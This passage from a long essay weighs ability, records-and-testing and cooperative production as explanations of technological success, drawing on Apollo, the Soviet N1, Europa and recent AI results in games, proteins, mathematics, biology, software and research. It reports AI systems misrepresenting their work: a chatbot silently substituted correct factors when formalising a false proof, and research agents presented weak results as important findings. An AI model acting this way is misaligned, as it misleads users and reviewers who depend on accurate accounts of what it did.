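In the radar case, the record was good but nobody acted on it. Most of the other cases involved a bad configuration record, which is meant to show what the machine is like now. The record-and-test account is more concerned with records of past trials, such as Project First's history of its injectors. The programmers needed only the current delay of the lunar module's engine, not its history.

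Apollo needed a record of design changes because the people who changed the engine and the people who programmed the computer worked for different organisations. A clockmaker working alone has much less need of one, because he knows what he has changed. On balance, configuration control is better evidence for the cooperative production account than for the record-keeping account, although records made the cooperation possible.

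It also could not replace people who knew the equipment. George Silver, an expert on the lunar module's guidance system, was watching Apollo 11's landing at home on television when he heard the alarms. He remembered the radar fault from the earlier tests. After the team at MIT did some more analysis, he got the explanation to MIT's representatives in Houston less than an hour before the astronauts were due to leave the Moon.

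## The Soviet N1 and Europe's Europa: able engineers, failed rockets

Apollo had able engineers, thorough testing and strict coordination, so its success can't show which mattered most. Two failures from the same period help separate these factors, because their builders were also highly trained and worked with the same physics. The Soviet N1, a Moon rocket about the size of the Saturn V, flew four times between 1969 and 1972, and each flight ended before the first stage finished burning. Europa, a much smaller satellite launcher that several European governments built together, never put anything into orbit.

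### Thirty engines and a quarrel about fuel

Sergei Korolev, whose design bureau had launched the first satellite and the first person into space, led the N1 project. He expected Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, to supply the rocket's engines. But Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, which would lift more, while Glushko had switched to nitrogen tetroxide and a form of hydrazine. These propellants are poisonous, but a missile can stand ready for a long time with them in its tanks.

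Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, recounts that a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, met in July 1962 to settle Korolev and Glushko's dispute over propellants. Glushko said the Americans were urgently moving to his propellants, and Korolev said that 19 of their 21 larger engines used oxygen. The commission sided with Korolev. Glushko refused to make oxygen engines for the N1, so the work went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine.

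Glushko had some reason for his refusal. In the early 1950s he had tried to build a large oxygen engine with a single chamber, and one model after another exploded because of the kind of instability that later destroyed F-1s and took NASA years to fix. Kuznetsov's engines were much smaller, with about 150 tonnes of thrust each against the F-1's 690. The first stage needed 24 of them, and then 30 when Korolev raised the rocket's payload from 75 to 95 tonnes so that a single launch could carry a landing mission. The Soviet engineers had to get all 30 to run together.

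If each of the N1's 30 engines had a 1% chance of failing, all of them would work on about 74% of launches (0.99³⁰). A rocket that could survive one failure would succeed on about 96%. The N1 therefore had a control system, KORD, that monitored every engine. If one malfunctioned, KORD shut it down along with the opposite engine to keep the thrust balanced. But the 96% figure assumes that engines fail independently.

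### The missing test stand

In 1962 Korolev agreed to the removal of a plan for a stand to fire the complete first stage from a draft government decree. Korolev's deputy Chertok (2011) explains in his memoir, *Rockets and People*, that Korolev hoped to manage by firing single engines on existing stands. Leonid Voskresensky, another deputy, demanded a stand for every stage, and the director of the main test centre agreed with him. However, the first stage was too big to transport to the centre by rail, ship or air. Workers had to build it at the launch site in Kazakhstan, so the stand would have had to be there too, which required time and money.

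The argument became so bitter that Korolev threatened to beat Voskresensky with a stick, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, also by Siddiqi. Voskresensky resigned in 1964. Chertok also regrets that officials rejected a proposal to start with a smaller rocket made from the N1's second and third stages. It would have tested those stages in flight and been useful in its own right.

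Kuznetsov's engines made testing harder still. Small explosive charges opened their valves, which could not close again, so an engine that had fired on the ground could not then fly. Testing the whole first stage would have used up 30 engines. Instead, the factory fired a sample from each batch (two engines out of six, by the usual account) and delivered the rest unfired if the sample passed. This works well for faults that affect a whole batch, but if only one of the six engines is faulty, a random sample of two will miss it two times out of three.

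The N1 flew with working engines in every stage from its first launch, much as the Saturn V did under all-up testing, but the Saturn V's stages had already fired on the ground.

### The four launches

The first N1 took off on 21 February 1969. Chertok, who was responsible for its control systems, describes what went wrong. The explosive charges that opened the valves also made the voltage in the long cables oscillate. The KORD system wrongly registered the oscillation as a pump spinning too fast in engine 12, and shut down engines 12 and 24 less than half a second after liftoff. The rocket flew on with the other 28 engines. Vibration then broke two thin pipes that led to pressure sensors. Hot gas from one mixed with kerosene from the other, and the mixture caught fire 55 seconds into the flight.

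At 68 seconds the fire burned through the insulation on the cables. KORD, which was meant to protect the rocket if one engine failed, had sensor wires in the same bundles as power cables, so current leaked into them. The system registered the current as dangerous pulsations in the engines and shut down all 28 almost simultaneously.

The engineers separated the cables and wrapped the engines in asbestos. But at a meeting in May Vladimir Barmin, who was in charge of the launch facilities, pointed out that the engines could just as easily have stopped 50 seconds earlier. He proposed blocking any shutdown for the first 15 to 20 seconds so that the rocket would at least clear the pad. Chertok and his colleagues promised to look into it but did not have time before the next launch. On 3 July the second N1 fell back onto its pad. The explosion threw a 400-kilogram tank onto a roof seven kilometres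 away and put the pad out of use for 18 months.

| Launch | Cause of the failure | Would a ground firing of the whole stage have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| February 1969 | False signals, broken pipes and a fire made KORD shut down every engine | Very probably |
| July 1969 | An engine exploded at liftoff, probably because loose metal had entered its oxygen pump | Perhaps, if the metal was already there |
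| June 1971 | The rocket began to roll and its steering could not stop it | Less likely, because a stand holds the stage still |
| November 1972 | Shutting down some of the engines sent a surge through the pipes and burst the fuel system | Probably |

The answers in the last column are only estimates, but they suggest that a test stand would have helped a great deal without guaranteeing success. Chertok goes further, calling the first failure the logical result of saving money on the stand and saying that later events completely confirmed this. He isn't a neutral witness, since he was responsible for KORD and also led the inquiry into it. By custom, the chairman of an accident investigation appointed each "suspect" to investigate himself. But Chertok admits that KORD gave a false command, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission also considers the decision to skip the test fatal.

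The first failure is hard to attribute to any one specialist. The pipes, the power cables and KORD each had their own designers, and the rocket failed because of how these parts affected one another after a fire started. Siddiqi writes in his introduction to Chertok's memoir that the investigation after the fourth launch split between the makers of the rocket and the makers of its engines.

### Rival design bureaus

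Although the Soviet Union had a centrally planned economy, Siddiqi describes something closer to a market than to a single chain of command, in which the heads of design bureaus competed for contracts and appealed to powerful patrons. Officials often lacked the expertise to compare the proposals and feared offending the patrons, so they sometimes paid for two projects that did the same thing.

Glushko did not accept his 1962 defeat. He offered his engines to another designer, Mikhail Yangel, and later asked for the N1 to be redesigned around them. Then he joined Vladimir Chelomei, who ran a third large bureau, in proposing a rival Moon rocket, the UR-700. More than 500 organisations were already working on the N1 when the government funded the UR-700, which it cancelled in 1968. Meanwhile, Kuznetsov struggled to get time on test stands because Glushko's missile engines occupied most of them.

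The Moon programme was itself divided between two projects. One was to land on the Moon with the N1, and the other was to fly round it without landing, using one of Chelomei's rockets and a spacecraft from Korolev's bureau. Chertok says that neither the political leaders nor the engineers could concentrate on a single mission.

Duplication is sometimes justified. The Manhattan Project also paid for several methods at once, but Groves controlled all of them and could stop one or feed its output into another. Nobody had that power over Korolev, Glushko and Chelomei. Even Khrushchev failed to reconcile Korolev and Glushko when he invited them and their wives to his country house.

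Glushko took over Korolev's old organisation in 1974 and promptly proposed a family of large rockets that burned oxygen and kerosene. One of them, Energia, flew successfully in 1987 and 1988. The country's best engine designer could evidently make such engines, at least by the 1980s, but nobody had been able to make him try in the 1960s.

### Time, money, Korolev and the generals

The comparison with Apollo does not isolate the effect of organisation, because the Soviet programme also started later, had less money, lost its leader and had weaker political support.

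On 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, the Soviet government committed itself to a Moon landing. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* notes that by then the Saturn I had been flying since October 1961 and had carried a test version of the Apollo spacecraft. The late start could easily explain why the Americans landed first, but it is a weaker explanation for why the N1 never worked. NASA landed eight years and two months after Kennedy's speech. The same amount of time after the Soviet commitment would be early October 1972, and the fourth N1 failed that November. Work on the N1 had also begun before 1964, although NASA had an even longer head start with the F-1 engine.

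The budget could explain much more. In his introduction to the memoir, Siddiqi puts the cost of the Soviet programme at 4 to 4.5 billion roubles, or roughly $12 to 13.5 billion. That is about half of the $25.8 billion that The Planetary Society gives for Apollo, though converting Soviet prices into dollars is always doubtful. More money might well have paid for the test stand. But the rivalry partly caused the shortage, because the UR-700 and other duplicate projects used up money and engineers, so the effects of budget and organisation cannot simply be separated.

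Korolev died in January 1966. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says that his death hampered the programme, while Smithsonian magazine says the Soviets would probably have lost the race even if he had lived. The timing supports the second view. Korolev was alive when the programme made its most important decisions, and he backed all three: choosing Kuznetsov, using many small engines and not building the stand. His successor, Vasily Mishin, had less authority, but that probably mattered more after the failures, when the programme needed defending.

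The armed forces ran most of the Soviet space programme and did not want a Moon rocket. They were trying to catch up with the Americans in nuclear missiles, and the same design bureaus made both missiles and space rockets. Korolev tried to interest them with schemes such as an "orbital belt" of hundreds of military satellites, and admitted that some of his ideas might seem fantastic. In 1965 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told officers that the country could not afford flights to the Moon and would not make them. This low priority explains much of the shortage of money. It also helps explain why Glushko could refuse to cooperate, since the generals needed his engines for their missiles.

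In the magazine article, Siddiqi says the late start was not the most important problem, and he gives more space to chaotic management and then to lack of money. In *Fighting Each Other* he puts still more weight on the break between Korolev and Glushko, which he says doomed the rest of the project. Chertok emphasises the missing test stand and the scattering of effort. Neither blames a lack of engineering talent. With only one N1 programme and one Saturn V programme to compare, nobody can say how much each cause contributed, but lack of money and divided authority together seem enough to explain most of the gap.

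### What the same engineers achieved

Korolev's bureau had an excellent record before the N1. Its R-7 missile failed on its first two flights, in May and July 1957, but succeeded in August, and in October an R-7 launched Sputnik. In 1961 a version of the rocket carried Gagarin into orbit, and its descendants were still carrying crews decades later. In May 1969, between the first two N1 launches, two Soviet probes reached Venus.

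These successes make it hard to argue that the engineers weren't good enough. They also count against the simplest criticism of Soviet organisation, because much the same system had produced Sputnik.

Scale may partly explain the difference. Launching, finding the fault and launching again worked well with the R-7, when the team could fly three times in three months. The N1 flew only four times in nearly four years. Each attempt destroyed a far more expensive rocket, and the faults often came from interactions among its 30 engines. Even so, the method might eventually have succeeded. Two improved rockets were nearly ready when the government suspended the programme in 1974, and Mishin believed the N1 would be fully operational within two years, though nobody can know whether he was right.

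Kuznetsov's engines were also better than the N1's record suggests. He developed an improved version that engineers could fire on the ground and then fly. Managers kept 150 of these in a storehouse for nearly twenty years, and in the 1990s the American company Aerojet bought about three dozen. In 2013 two of them powered the first stage of an American rocket called Antares on a successful launch, some forty years after Kuznetsov's factory had made them. In October 2014 another Antares exploded after an oxygen pump in one of its engines failed. Still, Aerojet's purchase suggests that the N1 programme did not fail because its engineers were incompetent.

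### Europa's three national stages

In 1960 Britain cancelled a missile called Blue Streak and looked for another use for it. According to Krige's *The Launch of ELDO*, Britain then proposed a civilian satellite launcher, brought in France, and had to deal with German and Italian objections. These negotiations produced the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which Belgium and the Netherlands also joined. Britain supplied Blue Streak as Europa's first stage, France built the second stage, Coralie, and West Germany the third, Astris. Italy worked on the test satellite.

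This division of labour was a diplomatic bargain. Each government paid and supervised its own firms, and ELDO's small central staff could not overrule them. Venditti (2019) describes constant financial and managerial problems. It cites the historians John Krige and Arturo Russo, who listed the lack of a common institutional framework among the main obstacles to a European space policy.

Blue Streak flew by itself five times between 1964 and 1966, and four of those flights succeeded. After that, no flight with a working upper stage achieved its goal.

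| Flight | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| August 1967 | The French second stage did not ignite |
| December 1967 | The British and French stages did not separate |
| November 1968 | The German third stage exploded |
| July 1969 | The third stage's engine did not start |
| June 1970 | The third stage worked, but the cover over the satellite did not come off |
| November 1971 | The third stage broke up |

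This is close to what the cooperative production account predicts when coordination fails. The failed separation in December 1967 is the clearest example, because it happened where British hardware met French. But it would be wrong to blame a national boundary for all six failures. The explosion and the break-up may have been mainly faults in one country's stage. Separating stages and starting an engine at high altitude are difficult even when one company builds the whole rocket. Blue Streak had also had years of development as a military missile, while the two upper stages were new.

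Money and politics also complicate this comparison. Britain and Italy left the project in 1969, and France and Germany paid 90% of the cost of the next version, Europa 2, according to daviddarling.info, an online encyclopedia. Europa 2 launched only once, in November 1971. Stephen Johnson, the historian of systems management, contrasts ELDO with Apollo and blames ELDO's organisation for its failures.

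### From Europa to Ariane

In 1973 the European governments agreed to build a new rocket, Ariane, on different terms. France paid most of the cost, and its space agency, CNES, managed the whole project. Other countries still got contracts, but one organisation could now decide how the parts would fit together. ELDO merged with its sister organisation for space science to form the European Space Agency in 1975. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979, and the original version succeeded on nine of its 11 launches.

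This before-and-after comparison is in some ways better than the one between the N1 and the Saturn V, because many of the same countries and firms took part both times, and Europe's engineers presumably hadn't become much cleverer in eight years. But they had become more experienced. Ariane's designers based its first stage on work for Europa 3, a rocket that ELDO had planned but never built. France had also launched satellites with a smaller rocket of its own since 1965, so it already knew how to reach orbit when it took charge of Ariane.

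## AI systems as test cases: games, proteins, mathematics and software

AI developers have applied broadly similar methods, mostly large neural networks that learn from examples or by trial and error, to fields that differ greatly in what people had already recorded and how fast anyone can check an attempt. A computer chess game can produce a result within minutes, and a loss destroys nothing, whereas the engineers of the N1 and Europa rockets waited months for each launch, which destroyed the rocket.

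| Field | Record available at the start | What checks an attempt | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules, and human games if wanted | The rules | Seconds or minutes |
| Protein structure | Decades of measured structures | A laboratory measurement | Often months |
| Mathematics | Published mathematics | A proof checker or a human referee | Minutes or hours with a checker, months with a referee |
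| Laboratory work | Manuals, papers and videos | The experiment itself | Days or weeks |
| Software | Existing code | Automated tests, then reviewers, then users | Minutes to months |
| AI research | Papers and code | Experiments, then other researchers' judgement | Hours to months |

Progress seems to depend on the factors in the last two columns, which suggests that ability is not all that matters. But the comparison is rough, because the systems differ from one field to another and companies put a lot of effort into problems that are easy to check.

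### Games without human records

Nobody had found good rules of thumb for programming a computer to play Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, describes how AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, first learned from databases of human games. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games by playing against itself. AlphaZero then used the same method for chess, shogi and Go.

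AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The program uses this output to look ahead and choose each move until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network towards the moves the search ranked highest and towards the actual result, and the improved network plays the next games.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. It could produce its own record of what works because the rules of chess provided an instant, free test. This favours the record-and-test account, but not the version in which a learner must inherit knowledge from earlier generations.

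AlphaZero also became very good at judging positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program it beat, examined 70 million. This is fair evidence for attributing its success to ability, but AlphaZero developed that ability through testing.

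In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) explain why the choice of opponent matters. A beginner who played only grandmasters would never win, and so would never find out which moves were better. In self-play, the opponent is always about as good as the learner. But they argue that self-play eventually stagnates in two-player contests, because strong players have only a few strategies left to try.

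Outside games, a system can't generate all the data it needs by itself. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics. The algorithm could not have predicted the result. Rocketdyne had the same difficulty with the F-1 engine, since nobody could write down the rules governing its flame as completely as the rules of chess.

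### Proteins and a shared archive

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape can take months or years. In 1971 researchers set up the Protein Data Bank, a public archive for the structures they had measured. By the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, the archive held about 170,000 structures, or about 14,000 years of work even at one month per structure.

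Protein structure prediction also had a good test. Since 1994 the organisers of a contest called CASP have given teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the teams can't adjust their predictions to fit the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

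AlphaFold would have been impossible without the archive, which strongly supports the record-and-test account. However, rival teams could use the same archive and enter the same contest, so the records can't explain why DeepMind did far better than any of them in 2020. Much of its lead probably came from talent and money, which gave it better ideas and more computing power.

By the 2024 contest, the best methods predicted the shapes of most single proteins well. They were less reliable for RNA, which has a much smaller archive of measured structures, and for how antibodies attach to their targets.

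### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematicians already have a large published record, and they can now test a proof without waiting for a referee. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which every step must follow from axioms or from results already proved. Lean either accepts the proof or reports where it fails. A computer attempting one proof a minute could make 2,000 attempts in a day and a half, whereas Project First's 2,000 engine tests took four years.

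This works because a theorem is true once every step of its proof follows, and no experiment can overturn it. An engine has to be built and tested, because a design that works on paper may still explode.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model it had not made public. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. OpenAI said that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

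About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, and the share was still about 42% at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others. Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the manuscripts without a Lean proof, and checking those still requires mathematicians to read hundreds of difficult papers.

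Even a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true. They gave OpenAI's chatbot a false proof, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this equals −1, whereas the original expression equals 1. The chatbot was supposed to translate the argument into Lean. Instead it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem had passed the test, but the user's argument was still wrong.

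Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI had announced in September that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, which would settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In one place the written paper gives a stronger estimate than the Lean version proves. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But mathematicians who want to learn from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked its argument.

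The paper also reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a result on another famous problem, in Yang–Mills theory, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. Until the company releases the proof, nobody else can check it or build on it.

If most of these results hold up, they are the best recent evidence for the ability account. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* cites the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to close to that of a top researcher within a single year. The published literature can't have improved nearly as much in that time. AI systems can also perform well without a proof checker. In July 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad without any tools,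 and three former medallists graded its answers by hand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

But developers can also train a model on many attempts that a checker has marked, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games, so some of the new ability may have come from testing. The evidence on cooperation is mixed. One agent was apparently enough for most of the October results. OpenAI used a large number of agents on Navier–Stokes, but nobody outside the company knows whether it needed them.

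### Novices in a laboratory

A proof checker cannot help someone keep cells alive in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. These models outperformed experts on some written tests of biology. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance.

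Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group tended to get further through the steps and did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial had so few successes that it can't rule out a sizeable benefit. Given the margin of error, the success rate of the group using the models could be anywhere from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may well give better advice. At one point, for example, the older models often recommended the wrong materials.

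Still, over 90% of both groups failed, although everyone had access to a huge written record and half of them also had a knowledgeable adviser. This resembles the F-1's welds, which nobody could learn to make from a drawing. The result counts equally against a version of the ability account in which good advice replaces practice and a version of the record-and-test account that counts only written records. Individual ability seemed to matter a little. In the group without AI, people who scored higher on non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could test this.

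### More code and the same reviewers

Software developers don't have to handle cells, and they can run most tests in minutes. They usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. This process is a quicker and less formal version of Apollo's configuration control.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Comparing developers with their own earlier output, and allowing for changes that affected everyone, gives a smaller increase of about 46%.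 The exact figure is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much.

The reviewers couldn't keep up because the company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold while its reviewers increased 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
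| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The cooperative production account predicts roughly this result when one part of a process speeds up and another doesn't. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found an even larger gap between writing code and finishing products. According to MIT Sloan in September 2026, they estimated that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

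Someone who attributes technological success to ability could reply that the bottleneck will disappear if AI reviewers become as good as human ones. He and colleagues found some support for this, because the share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase. But reversals are a crude measure of code quality, because code can become harder to maintain for years before anyone removes it.

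The decline in human review may also be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and this share stayed steady. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for most of the gap.

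At the company He and colleagues studied, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in collections of code begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could have been due to chance. Old programs often depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, so tacit knowledge is one possible reason for the difference. But the newer code also used more modern technology, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

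### Research without an agreed test

AI research consists largely of writing software and running experiments on it, so an AI system that programs well might be expected to do AI research well too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet public. They gave AI agents each paper's main question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, computers for experiments and internet access. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

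The agents did all the engineering without human help. But the original authors graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents understood the questions and proposed ideas much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had invented or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

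This counts against the view that records and frequent tests are enough. The agents had plenty of both but made poor use of them, much like the engineers who documented the radar fault before Apollo 11 and didn't correct it. The agents lacked judgement about which experiments were worth doing and when to start again. That favours the ability account, provided that such judgement counts as ability. It might instead be tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up over years of working with others. Waldinger's finding that PhD students depended heavily on the quality of their department fits the tacit knowledge explanation.

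Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and repeating one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. But both companies have since released stronger models.

In mathematics, by contrast, OpenAI's model apparently needed only about three hours of computing for a typical result, though it was a different model and the company chose which results to publish. A mathematical problem usually specifies in advance what counts as an answer, just as the Wrights knew how much lift their wing had to produce. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what was good enough, and they set the standard too low.

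## What each explanation predicts about the returns to artificial intelligence

The returns to intelligence are how much faster people reach a goal when they apply more cognitive ability to it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that people are not used to asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The three explanations imply different answers, and therefore different predictions about how much AI will speed up technological progress.

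### Three forecasts

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky has long defended a similar view. The ability account leads naturally to this forecast, because if progress is held back mainly by a lack of intelligence, more intelligence should soon bring large gains in most fields. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion doesn't follow automatically. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the machines may have to wait for something else.

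On the record-and-test account, slow experiments and a shortage of data will hold AI back. Amodei's 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists both among five things that could limit even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from humans (such as laws) and the laws of physics. Amodei still thought AI might achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

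Project First, the F-1 engine's test programme, shows how both views could be partly right. Its 2,000 firings would still have taken four years if AI engineers had analysed each one instantly but the test stands had been no faster. At the same rate of firing, the programme would have taken one year if the AI engineers had chosen the tests so well that they learned as much from 500. The record-and-test account therefore allows for large returns to intelligence where intelligence reduces the number of tests needed, but somebody still has to carry out the remaining tests.

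The cooperative production account predicts that the tasks AI can't do will limit the pace of progress. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations spread across many organisations, so no single AI project is likely to leave everyone else behind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations and institutions change slowly.

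| Account | Expected returns | Main limit | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Large in most fields, soon after AI overtakes the best people | How intelligent the AI is | Much more capable systems bring little extra progress |
| Record-and-test | Large where tests are quick and cheap, smaller elsewhere | Speed of experiments and supply of data | Rapid progress in a field where tests stay slow and few |
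| Cooperative production | Modest until AI can do most of the tasks | Tasks that still need people or other machines | A large speed-up while people still do most of the work |

### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones has built a model that makes the cooperative forecast precise and also includes ability. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), he divides research into many tasks. Machines do some of them and people do the others. "Machines" covers AI but also microscopes, particle accelerators and ordinary computers. The results depend mainly on three quantities:

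- the task share, γ, which is the fraction of research tasks that machines can do
- machine productivity, *M*, which is how good machines are, on average, at the tasks they do
- the bottleneck parameter, θ, which sets how far slow tasks hold back the rest.

In a simplified form with *n* equally important tasks, if *r*₁ is the amount of work a laboratory gets done on the first task, and so on, the rate of progress is proportional to

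[(*r*₁^θ + *r*₂^θ + … + *r*ₙ^θ) ÷ *n*]^(1/θ).

This is a kind of average. Suppose there are two tasks, both starting at 1, and AI raises one of them to 100. If θ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50.5. As θ approaches 0, the result approaches 10. If θ is −1, the result is 1.98, and it could never exceed 2 however much AI improved that one task. When θ is very negative, the result is close to the lower of the two values, as in the toy society whose output equals its lowest score.

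In his main examples, Jones sets θ at −1, so the tasks behave roughly as if the laboratory did them one after another. He also assumes that a third of research spending goes to machines, because labour's share is about two-thirds in American and international statistics.

If the laboratory divides the budget of a 12-month project in the best way, the machine tasks take a third of the money and a third of the time. They last four months, and the human tasks last eight. If the machines became infinitely capable, their four months would shrink to nothing, and the laboratory could spend the money it saved on people. It would then have 50% more for the human tasks, which would cut the eight months to 5.3. Progress would be 2.25 times as fast, which is the largest gain that better machines could produce.

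But AI is only one kind of research machine. If it does half of the machine tasks, and other machines, such as microscopes, do the other half no faster than before, the ceiling falls to 1.44. The ceiling rises if AI also takes over some of the human tasks. The table shows the same 12-month project for each of Jones's cases.

| What infinitely capable machines do | Time left with no extra spending on other tasks | Time left after moving the saved money | Speed-up |
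|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 10 months | 8.3 months | 1.44 times |
| All the machine tasks | 8 months | 5.3 months | 2.25 times |
| All the machine tasks and 25% of the human ones | 6 months | 3 months | 4 times |
| All the machine tasks and 90% of the human ones | 24 days | 1.6 days | 225 times |

The last figure depends heavily on moving the money to the remaining human tasks. The laboratory would have to spend 15 times as much on them as before, and 15 times as many people would have to finish them 15 times as fast. That seems unlikely, given that Phillips's team thought North American Aviation could have done its job better with fewer people. If the laboratory could not usefully spend more on those tasks, the ceiling would be 15 instead of 225.

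Jones also considers machines that take over every human task without becoming any better on average. If machines do half of all tasks at the start, this makes progress 2.25 times as fast, exactly the same gain as from infinite ability at the tasks they already do. When machines' ability and their range of tasks increase together, there is no ceiling on the speed of progress, which is the sort of joint dependency that Yudkowsky described.

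Some writers call AI "transformative" if it causes a change as big as the industrial revolution, which Jones interprets as a tenfold rise in the rate of progress. Amodei expects roughly the same rise in biology. With θ at −1, a tenfold rise is impossible until AI can do about half of the human research tasks. If AI can do 60% of them, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, but at 80% about 10 times would be enough. Amodei has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to this model, it would fall short of a tenfold speed-up in any field where most of the human tasks have to happen outside the datacentre.

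### How strong the bottlenecks are

These results change a great deal with θ. The table repeats three of the ceilings for stronger and weaker bottlenecks, using Jones's formulas.

| What infinitely capable machines do | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the machine tasks | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| Also 25% of the human tasks | 2.8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| Also 90% of the human tasks | 58 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

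At −0.1, the first ceiling would be about 86 times, and at 0 or above there would be no ceiling. Someone who accepts the whole model could therefore still expect a very large speed-up.

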